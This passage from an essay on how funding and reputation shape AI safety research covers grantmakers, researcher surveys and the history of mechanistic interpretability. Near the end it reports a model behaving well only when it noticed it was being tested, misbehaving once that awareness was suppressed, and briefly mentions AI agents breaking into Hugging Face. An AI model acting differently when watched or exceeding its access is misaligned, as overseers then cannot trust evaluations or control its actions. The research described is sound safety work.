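The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses temporary advisers, called recommenders. Each estimates how much good each additional sum would do at each applicant organisation, and software combines the estimates into a proposed set of grants. One enthusiastic recommender can be enough for an applicant to succeed, so an unfashionable agenda has a better chance than it would under a majority vote. Lightcone Commons, announced in 2026, uses the same method but plans to run four rounds a year and require less work from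 everyone involved.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who has served as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, used this procedure to challenge Muehlhauser. Recommenders investigate for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars to organisations that seem good and short of money. Alexander argued that if this works, Coefficient could do the same and would not be desperate for staff, and that if it doesn't, the fund should stop doing it. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well.

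Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation may have a funding gap because it wants to rely less on Coefficient, because its extra work falls below Coefficient's standard, or because it is waiting for staff there to review it again. He also suspected that in some cases Coefficient had unfavourable information that the recommenders lacked. Another commenter suggested that Coefficient tell the fund which explanation applied to each organisation.

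The theory of cascades partly supports that suggestion. If recommenders learned only that Coefficient had declined, they might give the decision too much weight. They would know to ignore it if they also learned that it had declined because a reviewer was busy.

*What's wrong with grantmaking?* proposes the more radical change of separating people from proposals. Funders would publish detailed project plans, and researchers would apply to carry them out. Funders could then choose projects for technical reasons and consider applicants' abilities afterwards. This would suit work that can be specified in advance, such as building a tool, better than open-ended theory. It would also give more power to whoever writes the plans.

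### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, set up the Alignment Project partly to bring other disciplines into the field. The fund has more than £27 million (about $36 million) and usually gives between £50,000 and £1 million per project. It is much smaller than Coefficient, but it funds only alignment research.

Its backers include government bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia, philanthropic funds such as Schmidt Sciences, and the companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which has its own AI safety programme, also supports it. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million (roughly £5.6 million), about a fifth of the total.

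OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* lists subjects the fund covers, including computational complexity theory, game theory, cognitive science and cryptography. It argues that companies are best placed to do research that needs advanced models and a lot of computing power, while independent researchers can explore ideas that don't fit any company's plans. Some of those ideas would still matter if today's dominant methods stopped working. In terms of Kitcher's model, OpenAI is funding people to work on the less crowded agendas.

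Experts review the proposals, and seven named advisers guide the fund's research focus. The fund introduces one adviser, Buck Shlegeris, as the head of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. It introduces the others by their university or company posts, including the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio. Well-known academics may persuade their colleagues that alignment is respectable, which helps a funder that wants to bring new people into the field.

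The same advisers could also influence which research is funded. Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, another theoretical computer scientist, both praise approaches that seek provable guarantees. That is a plausible technical reason to favour these approaches for systems that may face determined attackers. But a fund with different advisers might have favoured other approaches, and applicants who read the page can see which arguments are likely to be well received.

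OpenAI states that its money does not influence the selection process and that it pays for more projects that reviewers have already vetted. Because the vetting came first, OpenAI had little chance to influence the reviewers' verdicts in that round. In later rounds, applicants will know who the backers are and may adapt their proposals without being asked.

Schmidt Sciences has also tried to attract academics. *Funding*, a list of opportunities from March 2026, includes the organisation's programme of grants up to $5 million for research on understanding, predicting and controlling risks from advanced AI. A separate pilot offered $300,000 to $1 million for interpretability methods that detect or reduce deceptive behaviour in language models. Because the pilot was specifically for work on deception, a proposal that merely adopted the popular label "interpretability" would be a poor fit.

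### When a backer's reputation does harm

Association with a famous funder can become a liability. The FTX Future Fund, which supported AI safety among other causes, drew its money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange and collapsed with it in November 2022. Bankman-Fried, a prominent supporter of effective altruism, was later sentenced to 25 years in prison for fraud. Pollard (2026) recounts in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the movement's reputation suffered, although its ideas are now regaining support among technology workers.

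The FTX fraud had no bearing on whether the research was sound, so the collapse could help separate the effects of reputation from those of merit. Grantees are a poor test because they lost money just as their backer was disgraced, and either could explain a fall in their hiring or output. A better comparison would use groups that people associated with effective altruism but that had never received FTX money. If these groups lost other donors while similar groups without the association did not, reputation would be the more likely cause.

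Effective altruism already had a reputation as an obstacle in some academic departments. Transformer reported that Naomi Saphra compared academics' suspicion of the alignment community to suspicion of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Donors close to the movement pay for so much AI safety work that few non-profits can avoid the association entirely.

Recipients also have a financial reason to keep some distance. Muehlhauser acknowledges that some grantees are looking for money from elsewhere, which is scarcer than Coefficient's. FAR.AI says its mix of funders helps protect its independence and withstand changes in funding. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare charity, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to depend too heavily on one funder. After FTX collapsed, an organisation could reach that conclusion for financial reasons alone.

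Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It presented the new name as part of a plan to work with more donors, after years of relying mainly on Tuna and Moskovitz. Its growing role as an adviser to other funders fits this explanation. A new name may also weaken an organisation's old associations, but Coefficient did not give this as a reason.

### The new money in 2026

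By late 2026 the main question for many grantmakers was how to spend much more money. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the price when the company went public in November. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, and it matches employees' gifts of shares. Pollard notes that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

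Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, reports that the pledge is voluntary and revocable, according to the company's own filing. The pledge's value rose about 40% in the month after that $80 billion estimate. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years. The founders' pledge would shrink from its higher value to about $22 billion. Tallinn and Moskovitz, who are longer-standing funders, may also be heavily invested in AI, in which case they would lose money at the same time.

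*The funding conversation we left unfinished*, written in December 2025, compares the present with the months before FTX collapsed, when effective altruists had only begun to discuss how sudden wealth was changing their community. A fall in share prices would be enough to cause grantees the same practical difficulty, even without fraud.

Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, is concerned about the independence of outside scrutiny of AI companies, which would depend increasingly on those companies' share prices if more of its funding came from AI wealth. Redwood Research, which has a $36 million grant from Coefficient, was one of two groups that OpenAI brought in after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy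 across all causes.

Another question is how quickly the OpenAI Foundation should spend its money. It committed $25 billion in 2025 without setting a deadline, and in March 2026 promised to spend at least $1 billion within a year, as Fortune (2026) reported. Its spending had fallen from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*. *$1 billion is not enough* argues that the foundation should spend tens of billions a year, because waiting risks losing the money in a crash or spending it too late to help. Alignment research may receive only a small part of the money, because the foundation also supports health research, workers and communities, and its work on "AI resilience" includes biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people.

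Spending faster requires more people who can judge proposals. Muehlhauser expects a new grantmaker at Coefficient to direct more than $30 million in their first year, and says that without enough staff the money would sit unused. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a careers guide from 80,000 Hours, a charity funded mainly by Coefficient, warns that much of the new money could take years to distribute. On the bulletin's forecasts, Coefficient will give away about $14 million per member of its AI safety staff in 2026, Longview $27 million, and the OpenAI Foundation $125 million.

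Marcus Abramovitch, a commenter on Muehlhauser's post, doubted that there was a shortage of grantmakers. By his rough estimate, about 1,400 people worked on AI safety and 50 made grants, or 28 workers per grantmaker, and many of the 1,400 worked at companies and needed no grant. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that the relevant number was how many people could work in the field if someone funded them. Abramovitch was unconvinced, and suggested that if money was plentiful and projects were scarce, some grantmakers should run projects themselves.

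If staff numbers don't keep up, the way funders cope could affect how much reputation matters. They could make larger grants to organisations they already know, which takes little time and favours established names. Or they could hire more temporary recommenders or regrantors, and accept more mistakes in return for a wider range of judgements. Coefficient Giving has also returned to public appeals with *Project Tailwind*, launched by September 2026, which invites people to start ambitious AI safety projects. An open invitation can reach people the funder doesn't know, though the funder still has to choose founders as well as ideas.

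Grantmakers have a good argument for judging people. AI changes so quickly that a detailed plan may be out of date before the grant ends, and Coefficient's staff often help reshape projects after funding them. Success therefore depends partly on whether the team can carry out a good plan and abandon a bad one. Berger has pointed to MATS, a training programme that received its first $250,000 from Open Philanthropy in 2019, when it was a side project of students connected with Stanford. Its first group had five fellows. It now trains about 100 people at a time, which a funder that looked only at the original plan could hardly have foreseen.

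The example also shows that judging people is different from deferring to their reputation, because the students had little reputation. The argument supports choosing applicants through interviews, trial projects and a close look at their past work much more strongly than choosing them for a famous employer or an influential friend. Berger chose MATS as an example because it succeeded, so it can't show how often such bets fail.

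A funder could test the argument by scoring the people and the project separately before each decision, then checking two years later which score better predicted the results. Independent reviewers would have to judge those results without knowing the scores. The funder would also need to fund some strong projects by people with low scores, since otherwise it would never learn what they could have done.

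## Surveys, interviews and fieldwork among safety researchers

Researchers choose projects partly by guessing what funders, employers and colleagues will reward. Surveys and interviews are the best evidence of those guesses, since grant records show only which projects won money. They are much weaker evidence of how reputation affects outcomes, because someone who thinks that fame decides what gets noticed has not seen how the same work would have been received under another name.

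### How ideas and standing spread

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton University began studying the AI safety community in 2022. They examined its epistemic culture, the shared values and working habits by which a group decides what it knows. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the team had expected the FTX Future Fund's money to give a small, close-knit community much more influence. By the time their paper, *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, came out, the fund had collapsed, but the community had grown anyway.

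Ahmed recalled in Overthink's *Episode 101* that the team started with the Future Fund's grants to find out who did safety work. Many of these people had studied computer science, engineering, mathematics, statistics or physics, and had read the same few books on effective altruism and the risk of human extinction. Starting from one funder with ties to effective altruism would tend to find people who resembled each other, so the study may exaggerate how uniform the field is.

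The team then examined four activities, listed by Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, as forecasting, safety research, prize competitions, and community-building through career advice and web forums. To illustrate community-building, the paper gives the example of an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus reading group, discovers the forums, takes a job at an AI company to reduce the risks of AI, and reads the forums' research in the evenings. In 2023, a career adviser within effective altruism who was sympathetic to such careers described a similar pull on newcomers: their role models had often chosen this work, leading organisations gave it high status, and people who agreed with them faced fewer challenges than people who didn't.

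LessWrong's design also lets a user's reputation carry over from one post to the next. *From Paperclips to Bombs* describes how moderators review every first contribution and how some users' votes count for more than others'. Users whose earlier posts were popular gain stronger votes, and so more influence over what everyone else sees.

Forecasts can make an agenda look urgent, or too slow to matter, long before anyone knows whether the forecasts were right. Ahmed told Overthink that the community has its own polling organisations, whose figures on public fear of AI reach journalists and policymakers. Safety researchers post work on the forums without peer review, and others quickly build on it. Prize competitions draw people towards questions the organisers consider important, and by choosing winners the judges signal to everyone else whose answers to take seriously.

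Ahmed and colleagues argue that these activities reinforce one another. A student might find a training programme through career advice, write a forum post while enrolled, win a prize for it and then advise newcomers, all within one circle of people. Ahmed also told Hendrix about forum posts that advised people to play down a project's link to effective altruism. Following that advice would make it harder for outsiders to notice that several endorsements came from the same source. The study traces these connections but does not measure how often they change a career or a funding decision.

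Replies from people in the field were mixed. One LessWrong reader complained that the paper's introduction listed what the researchers had done without making their main finding clear. Frazier, a law professor who helps direct a centre on AI risk, gave a more substantial reply in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (2024). Frazier accepted that the community has spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, but thought it too varied in nationality, profession and financial interest to dismiss as insular. This is a fair reason not to treat its members as a single bloc, but some of Frazier's examples are people who merely share the community's concerns, and people from many countries and professions can still depend on the same funders and forums.

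The paper's own review was also somewhat insular, because the paper appeared in a special issue whose contributors reviewed one another's work. Several of them had struggled to publish elsewhere. The editors told Hendrix that earlier reviewers had called papers too negative or too general about people, criticisms the editors attributed to pressure not to criticise the field. Those earlier reviewers may have been right, and fellow critics of the field were unlikely to raise the same objections.

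*A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology paper from August 2026, interprets similar facts more charitably. It examines safety experiments, collaboration networks and job advertisements, and argues that the field's unclear boundaries are useful because they let universities, companies, non-profits and governments work together.

### A survey of alignment researchers

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024) surveyed about 125 alignment researchers on their own views and their predictions of the community's views. AE Studio, a company that looks for neglected approaches to alignment, recruited nearly all the respondents through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and offered to give $40 to charity for each one who was working on a grant. Most were under 30, men outnumbered women by almost nine to one, and 18% said they led or helped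 lead an alignment organisation.

Respondents to AE Studio's survey generally doubted that current research was on track to solve alignment or that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well. AE Studio concluded that funders should support more neglected approaches, which is the kind of work it does, but it published the raw data so others can check its analysis.

One critic, who gave up partway through the questionnaire, expected it to attract junior people with time to spare. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the sample had funding, about 75% had done the work for over a year, and respondents came from organisations including OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. One respondent was enough to put an organisation on that list, so the list is weak evidence of how well the sample represented senior staff. The charity choices give the critic some support, since 63 of the 93 donations went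 to MATS and AI Safety Camp, which both train newcomers. However, experienced researchers may also want to fund training.

AE Studio asked respondents to rate groups of agendas, using the categories in Gavin's 2023 index. Respondents rated evaluations and interpretability the most promising, followed by methods of controlling a model's behaviour, such as removing deception. Using AI to do the alignment work came next, and theory came last. A representative of MATS said that its applicants and mentors for summer 2024 had similar priorities, so the ranking was probably not peculiar to this sample.

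Respondents predicted the ranking very accurately. They were much worse at predicting some other views:

- Most did not expect artificial general intelligence within five years, but they thought their colleagues did.
- They expected colleagues to see work on safety and work on making AI more capable as incompatible, which most did not.
- They underestimated how hopeful their colleagues were about making significant progress on alignment in time.

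### What accurate predictions reveal

Researchers may have predicted the ranking so well because they had all seen the same evidence. For example, if evaluations keep finding serious problems in new models, each researcher could conclude independently that evaluations are promising and expect colleagues who saw the same results to agree.

Conformity would produce equally good predictions. If a few prominent people praised evaluations and everyone else adopted their opinion, each researcher could still predict what colleagues think. The survey took place only once, so it can't show whether opinions changed after new results or after a famous person's endorsement.

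AE Studio scored each answer from −2 to +2, then compared the total for respondents' own views with the total for their predictions of colleagues' views. These totals could match even if nobody knew anything about their colleagues. Suppose 70 of 100 researchers rate evaluations at +2 and the other 30 rate them at −1, for a total of 110. If everyone assumes that colleagues agree with them, the predictions also total 110, although 30 people have misjudged the majority. An analyst could use the public data to check whether people who disliked evaluations still predicted that others would like them. If they did, they knew something about the community, though they could have learned it from shared evidence or from the community's leaders.

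The wrong predictions are some evidence against conformity, because many respondents apparently believed their view of when powerful AI would arrive was unpopular and held it anyway. But people don't always act on their private opinions. As in an information cascade, a researcher could rate theory highly in a survey and still apply for a job in interpretability.

AE Studio suspected that evaluations and interpretability were popular partly because progress in them was easier to measure and more prestigious, but it did not ask respondents for their reasons. In optional written answers, some respondents described the community as small, insular and too influenced by a few "thought leaders". Others worried that unclear standards rewarded good communicators more than good researchers. AE Studio used a language model to summarise these answers, then chose the main points itself, and did not report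 how many people made each complaint.

### Hiring and publishing

Interviews show more closely how reputation affects particular decisions. Altair told Transformer that he preferred applicants he already knew because it saved effort. He did not claim that they did better research. An equally able stranger would still have been at a disadvantage. The interview can't show how many such strangers applied, or whether the preference hurt the team.

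Speed is also the usual reason for avoiding peer review. Jacob Hilton, who runs the non-profit Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that people who expect a sudden leap in AI within two years may feel they have no time to write papers. Krueger reported in 2023 that safety researchers outside universities gave him three other reasons: the people they wanted to reach already worked with them, they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, and they were too busy. None of these reasons involves avoiding criticism, but publishing informally still gives up the protection of double-blind review. Adam Gleave, the founder of FAR.AI, said that people had usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before it began.

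Publishing on a forum can also harm researchers' reputations elsewhere. Krueger wrote that some established academics judged LessWrong by its poorly supported claims and concluded that its users were confident but ignorant. The same post could therefore help a researcher get a job at a safety non-profit and hurt their chances in a university department.

Inside companies, researchers may have to consider the company's reputation as well as their own. The former OpenAI employee who said staff avoided projects they might not be able to publish called the review process an "enormous apparatus". A former researcher there also told Transformer that claims about AI's benefits were held to a much lower standard than claims about its harms. Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, felt fairly well protected from commercial pressure but thought this would be harder now.

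The anonymous employee's account is good evidence that some staff expected obstruction and planned around it. It can't show how many projects they dropped, or whether those projects would have succeeded. Citation records can't show this either, because they include only completed papers.

A larger study shows that a few striking stories can mislead readers about how common a pressure is. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, recruited mainly through a conference, and interviewed 17 of them. They asked what stopped the researchers from collecting data directly from people, for example through experiments or interviews.

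Reputation seemed important in the interviews. One theoretical researcher feared that colleagues would dismiss her studies of people as women's work. A doctoral student planned to slip the topics they cared about into a thesis that looked like conventional AI research, because their adviser wanted higher benchmark scores. A policy manager complained that people trusted company research because they assumed the companies had the best scientists. Another participant suspected that the safety community was prejudiced against universities.

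The survey results were different. Participants rated how much each barrier had affected them, from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact).

| Barrier | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Lack of time | 2.6 |
| Lack of funding | 2.3 |
| Lack of participants | 1.8 |
| Lack of collaborators | 1.7 |
| Effect on publication | 1.0 |
| Effect on career | 0.93 |

Career effects had the lowest average of the twelve barriers. Cost seems to better explain why many researchers avoid studying people. One interviewee had planned a study that would have cost $300,000, while another estimated that a computational paper costs under $1,000. Reputation may still matter a great deal to a minority, especially students who depend on one adviser. The survey could also have missed people who had left the field or stopped considering such work.

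### Whether status rewards the right work

People in the field disagree about whether its status system is a problem. Krueger argued that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum lack machine learning's established standards of rigour. He compared them to a poorly functioning social science, in which, he said, trends, personality and celebrity have too much influence over which research people admire. His description of social science was based on what he had heard, but he knew both the forums and university research well.

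A forum reader added that a fast-growing field offers status to people who publish quickly and claim large contributions. In the reader's view, researchers gain by coining terms, using impressive mathematics that supports no useful claim, and winning insiders' approval. Complaints that interpretability researchers rename older methods would fit this pattern. The reader also thought that people who believe alignment is the world's most important problem might hold back to avoid drawing attention away from better work.

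Some people have similar suspicions about funders. In an online debate about public funding, one participant argued that existing funders had at least understood the problem well enough to take it seriously before it became popular, and could therefore identify useful work. Another, citing conversations with funders, replied that most funding decisions in AI safety rest on "mostly superficial markers", with little attention to technical detail. Both could be right, because recognising an important problem takes less expertise than judging a technical proposal. Funders' published criteria cover both competence and references, so they don't resolve the disagreement.

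Defenders of status point out that a healthy field should reward useful work. One argued that status within the safety community clearly helps do this, but was less sure about money and prestige in the wider world. These could attract people who don't know how to contribute and would then have a reason to redefine success. For instance, they might widen "AI safety" to include problems with self-driving cars because those are easier to make prestigious.

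Another participant replied that AI research as a whole had become highly prestigious without slowing down. Plenty of people had joined for money or status, but the most productive groups had gained funding and visibility. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because developers can usually see whether a new AI system performs better than the last one, but nobody can yet test whether an alignment method would work on a far more capable system.

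The dispute therefore depends largely on how well researchers can recognise good alignment work. The participant who defended prestige thought such work was unusually easy to evaluate, easier than a builder's work on a house. Critics answered that the field has no reliable measure of progress, and that a paper's mathematics can be correct but irrelevant to real systems. The difficulty of evaluation probably varies between research agendas. Other people can rerun a capability evaluation, so its author's fame should matter less once they do. Where nobody can check results this way, high-status researchers may decide what counts as good research, and newcomers can then gain status only by doing that kind of research.

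One forum contributor proposed competitions in which judges would compare two anonymous alignment proposals point by point. Anonymity would stop the judges from favouring famous authors, but they would still need a standard for choosing the better proposal. If they had learned that standard from the field's most admired researchers, those researchers would influence the result.

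## Case history: mechanistic interpretability

Alignment researchers rank interpretability among the most promising agendas, but surveys don't show how it became so widely admired. Its history is better evidence, because two communities studied the insides of language models with similar methods. The older community published mainly at natural language processing conferences, while the newer one had a new name, "mechanistic interpretability", famous backers and generous funding. Comparing the two gives some idea of what those advantages added.

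### How the label changed its meaning

Chris Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" while at OpenAI, in a series of web articles published from March 2020 to April 2021. Most interpretability research at the time dealt with image classifiers and used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a model's decision. Researchers were losing confidence in these maps because some maps hardly changed when parts of the network were randomized, so they could not have been showing what the network had learned. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), Olah coined the term to distinguish his approach from saliency research.

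Olah's group looked for circuits, which are connected parts of a network that carry out a computation together. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei (2025) gives the example of a neuron that detects cars partly by checking whether wheel detectors are active below. Amodei and Olah left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, where they made this research central and turned from images to language. In 2021 Anthropic researchers compared the work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. The comparison caught on, and the term "mechanistic interpretability" spread with it.

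As more people used the term, its meaning loosened. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses.

| Use of the term | Research that counts | Research that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Finds causal mechanisms inside a network that help turn an input into an output | A study that only correlates neurons with inputs |
| Broad technical | Describes any part of a model's internals | A test that looks only at inputs and outputs |
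| Narrow cultural | Comes from the mechanistic interpretability community | A causal study of neurons by the older language community |
| Broad cultural | Any interpretability research, especially on language models | Nothing within interpretability |

In its narrow cultural sense, the label "mechanistic interpretability" describes a paper's authors rather than its methods. Neel Nanda, who now works at Google DeepMind, wrote a popular guide in 2022 that avoided a strict technical definition and said the field "feels distinct" because of its culture and research taste. Jacob Andreas, a language researcher, said in 2024 that the difference seemed to be "mainly a distinction of the authors' social network".

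Nanda also had trouble classifying individual papers in his guide. In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on two inputs, copies some internal activity from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. Nanda counted this technique as mechanistic and credited it to a 2022 paper on editing models, but he counted the paper itself as non-mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that two other groups had already applied the technique to neural networks in 2020. By 2024 the community had even adopted saliency methods, which Olah had coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to exclude.

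### Why established researchers adopted the name

Language researchers were analysing the insides of neural networks by 2016. In 2018 they started a workshop called BlackboxNLP, which immediately became one of the most popular at its host conferences, and in 2020 a leading conference in the field gave interpretability its own track. The subject was therefore well established before Anthropic existed, although many of the researchers working on it had earlier struggled to find an audience.

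Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that these researchers later took up the word "mechanistic" largely because of the people and money associated with it. Charities linked to effective altruism had granted millions of dollars for mechanistic interpretability. A Cornell professor reported that researchers who had not yet started a PhD were most excited about it, and student societies at elite universities discussed it over free meals. An established researcher who used the term could signal interest in that conversation without changing methods.

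This fits the theory of umbrella terms, in which researchers rename existing work once a label attracts money. But the evidence comes mainly from informed insiders and a few social media posts, and nobody has counted how many papers changed their label but not their content. Some researchers may have adopted the label because their work had become more causal. An analyst could check by comparing the methods and references in each researcher's papers before and after they first used it in a title.

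Saphra and Wiegreffe are not neutral, because they belong to the older community and both wrote papers in 2019 that they now list among the precedents. But they discussed their account with Olah and Nanda before publishing it, and they credit the newcomers as well as criticizing them.

### What was new, and who complained

The dispute over credit concerns three lines of research in particular.

| Topic | Earlier language research | What the newer community added |
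|---|---|---|
| Probing | From 2016, small classifiers trained to detect what information a model's internal activity contains | Methods that search for concepts without a labelled list |
| Neurons and attention heads | From 2017, neurons linked to sentiment or grammar, and attention heads linked to sentence structure | Circuits, which show how several components work together |
| Sparse coding | From 2018, representations of language in which only a few values are active at once | Application to commercial models, with tens of millions of features |

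Attention heads are the parts of a language model that move information between positions in a text. Earlier researchers had found individual heads with predictable behaviour, and Anthropic's researchers explained how pairs of heads work together to continue a pattern. Given "ABABA", one head helps to locate an earlier "A" and another picks out what followed it, so the model predicts "B". Saphra and Wiegreffe write that this discovery excited the older research community too. In their view, Olah's approach was new in research on images, but when it moved to language, its goals and methods continued existing work.

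Several language researchers complained publicly that the newcomers were ignoring this work. Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Yoav Artzi doubted that an ability the newcomers reported was new, and Shauli Ravfogel said another finding had appeared before. Tim Davidson was excited and worried to see the community rediscover known facts about the geometry of networks.

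The most specific complaint came from Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, who wrote in 2023 that a paper on representation engineering by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others failed "to engage with a large body of work" from the previous five years. Saphra and Wiegreffe list this among the complaints about the mechanistic community, although Hendrycks promotes representation engineering as an alternative to mechanistic interpretability. The complaint is good evidence that a well-known group, though not Anthropic, neglected earlier work.

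Much of this neglect came from ignorance. Popular tutorials began their history of language-model research in 2021 or 2022, so newcomers who learned from them would not have seen the earlier papers. Until mid-2023, the new community shared most of its findings on forums and chat servers and at invitation-only workshops, and some members opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI. Many language researchers did not know the community existed. A funder who read only one side's papers would have misjudged who discovered what, even if nobody meant to mislead.

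The newcomers also missed warnings from earlier work. By 2019, language researchers had found that badly designed probes could seem to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones, and had developed stricter comparisons in response. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes the same weakness in several current methods, which can produce plausible explanations of networks with random settings. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a faulty analysis appeared to find social emotions in a dead salmon.

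Saphra and Wiegreffe nevertheless attribute the subject's new popularity to the newcomers. Researchers already in the field may have lost some credit for their ideas but gained students, funding and readers from the attention. Merton made a similar point about famous scientists in general.

### Sparse autoencoders

Anthropic's work on sparse autoencoders is the clearest example of the field following the company. Sparse autoencoders address the problem that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. For example, Olah's group had found a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

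The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts with the activity patterns (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron responds to all three concepts, so its activity alone is hard to interpret. But if only one concept is present at a time, the pattern across both neurons identifies it.

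A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such patterns from a real network. It approximates each set of neuron activities, x, as a sum of learned patterns d₁, d₂ and so on:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₖdₖ

The number of patterns, k, is usually much larger than the number of neurons, and b is a fixed offset. The strengths f₁ to fₖ are never negative, and in a common version the training minimises

(squared error of the approximation) + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₖ).

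The second term penalises using many patterns at once, so most strengths end up at zero. A larger λ makes the penalty stronger. Researchers call each learned pattern a feature and try to name it by looking at the texts that activate it. Anthropic found features for hedging and for music that expresses discontent.

Anthropic published its first results in 2023 and later reported more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a "flurry of followup work" and cite eleven examples from 2024. The research group EleutherAI made it easier for outsiders to join in by releasing ready-made autoencoders for every layer of a model that anyone could download.

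Anthropic's name was probably not the only reason for the excitement. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues published similar findings the same year, so researchers had two sources of evidence that the method worked. The two papers resemble the pairs that Sato and colleagues looked for in citation records. An analyst could compare how often later papers cite each one first, or alone, though Anthropic's greater resources would complicate the comparison.

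### Google DeepMind changes course

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority. The team had spent much of 2024 on them but did not know how well they worked, because nobody has a list of a language model's true concepts to compare the autoencoders' features with. So the team compared autoencoders with a linear probe on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

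A linear probe is much simpler. Researchers collect labelled examples of harmful and harmless requests, then find a weighted sum of the model's internal activity that separates them. The team expected a detector built from a few autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar requests, because it would be based on meaningful concepts and be less likely to fit accidental patterns in the training examples.

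The linear probe was almost perfect, even on unfamiliar requests. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. One that used about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse on unfamiliar requests. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse when it used the autoencoder's approximation of the model's activity, which suggests that the approximation had lost relevant information.

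Autoencoders did help the team notice accidental patterns in its data. Removing these patterns also helped the linear probe, so the comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could achieve similar results on this kind of task too.

The DeepMind team did not consider its own test decisive. It also considered a run of disappointing results elsewhere and the shortage of clear successes, and speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested". The results were not all independent, since Nanda and Rajamanoharan co-wrote both the DeepMind post and the study by Kantamneni and colleagues. But these researchers were giving up on a method in which they had invested heavily. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes a similar experience, in which researchers "really wanted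 SAEs to win" but early gains kept disappearing when they tried harder to find a good simple alternative.

Later work has narrowed the claims made for sparse autoencoders. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, although their approximations accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Good approximation, which much of the field had been trying to improve, was therefore a poor sign that an autoencoder had found the right features. In 2026 Peng, Movva and colleagues defended autoencoders as a way to discover concepts that nobody had thought to look for, but accepted that other tools may be better for concepts researchers can already name.

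DeepMind's team went further in December 2025, announcing in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) that they had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They were disappointed with progress on that goal, including their own, and now preferred problems where they could measure success. In retrospect, they thought that in the first six months after Anthropic's 2023 paper they had learned little about whether autoencoders would fulfil their promise.

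Their main example of useful work came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it had become better at noticing tests. Researchers there compared the model's internal activity on two contrasting prompts, treated the difference as awareness of being tested, and subtracted it. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. Autoencoders had not produced a better way to do this, despite the field's effort on them.

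The example is good evidence that people who study model internals can help with safety, but weaker evidence for the original agenda, because the researchers did not need to understand in detail how the model worked. Nanda and colleagues say that their new approach is broader than mechanistic interpretability and that they don't mind what anyone calls their team.

### Amodei's appeal and Hendrycks's objection

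Amodei published his essay in April 2025, a month after DeepMind's first announcement. He compared the goal to an MRI scan that could find a wide range of problems in a model, and said he would "bet strongly" on reaching it within five to ten years. Anthropic wanted interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. It was also investing in interpretability startups, and Amodei urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to devote more resources to interpretability.

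Amodei argued that powerful AI might arrive before anyone could check its reasoning by looking inside it. He acknowledged that the science had so far advanced further than its practical use, but described an experiment in which teams searched for a flaw that colleagues had deliberately put into a model. Several teams found it, some of them with the help of interpretability tools.

Amodei's account of the field's history is generous to Anthropic. He goes from early work on images to Anthropic's language research in 2021 without giving specifics about the language researchers who came before. He warned that his view was coloured by what he had seen himself, and in his footnotes he credits a 2016 paper with the basic idea of superposition. A policymaker who read only the main text could still conclude that the study of language models' internals began at Anthropic.

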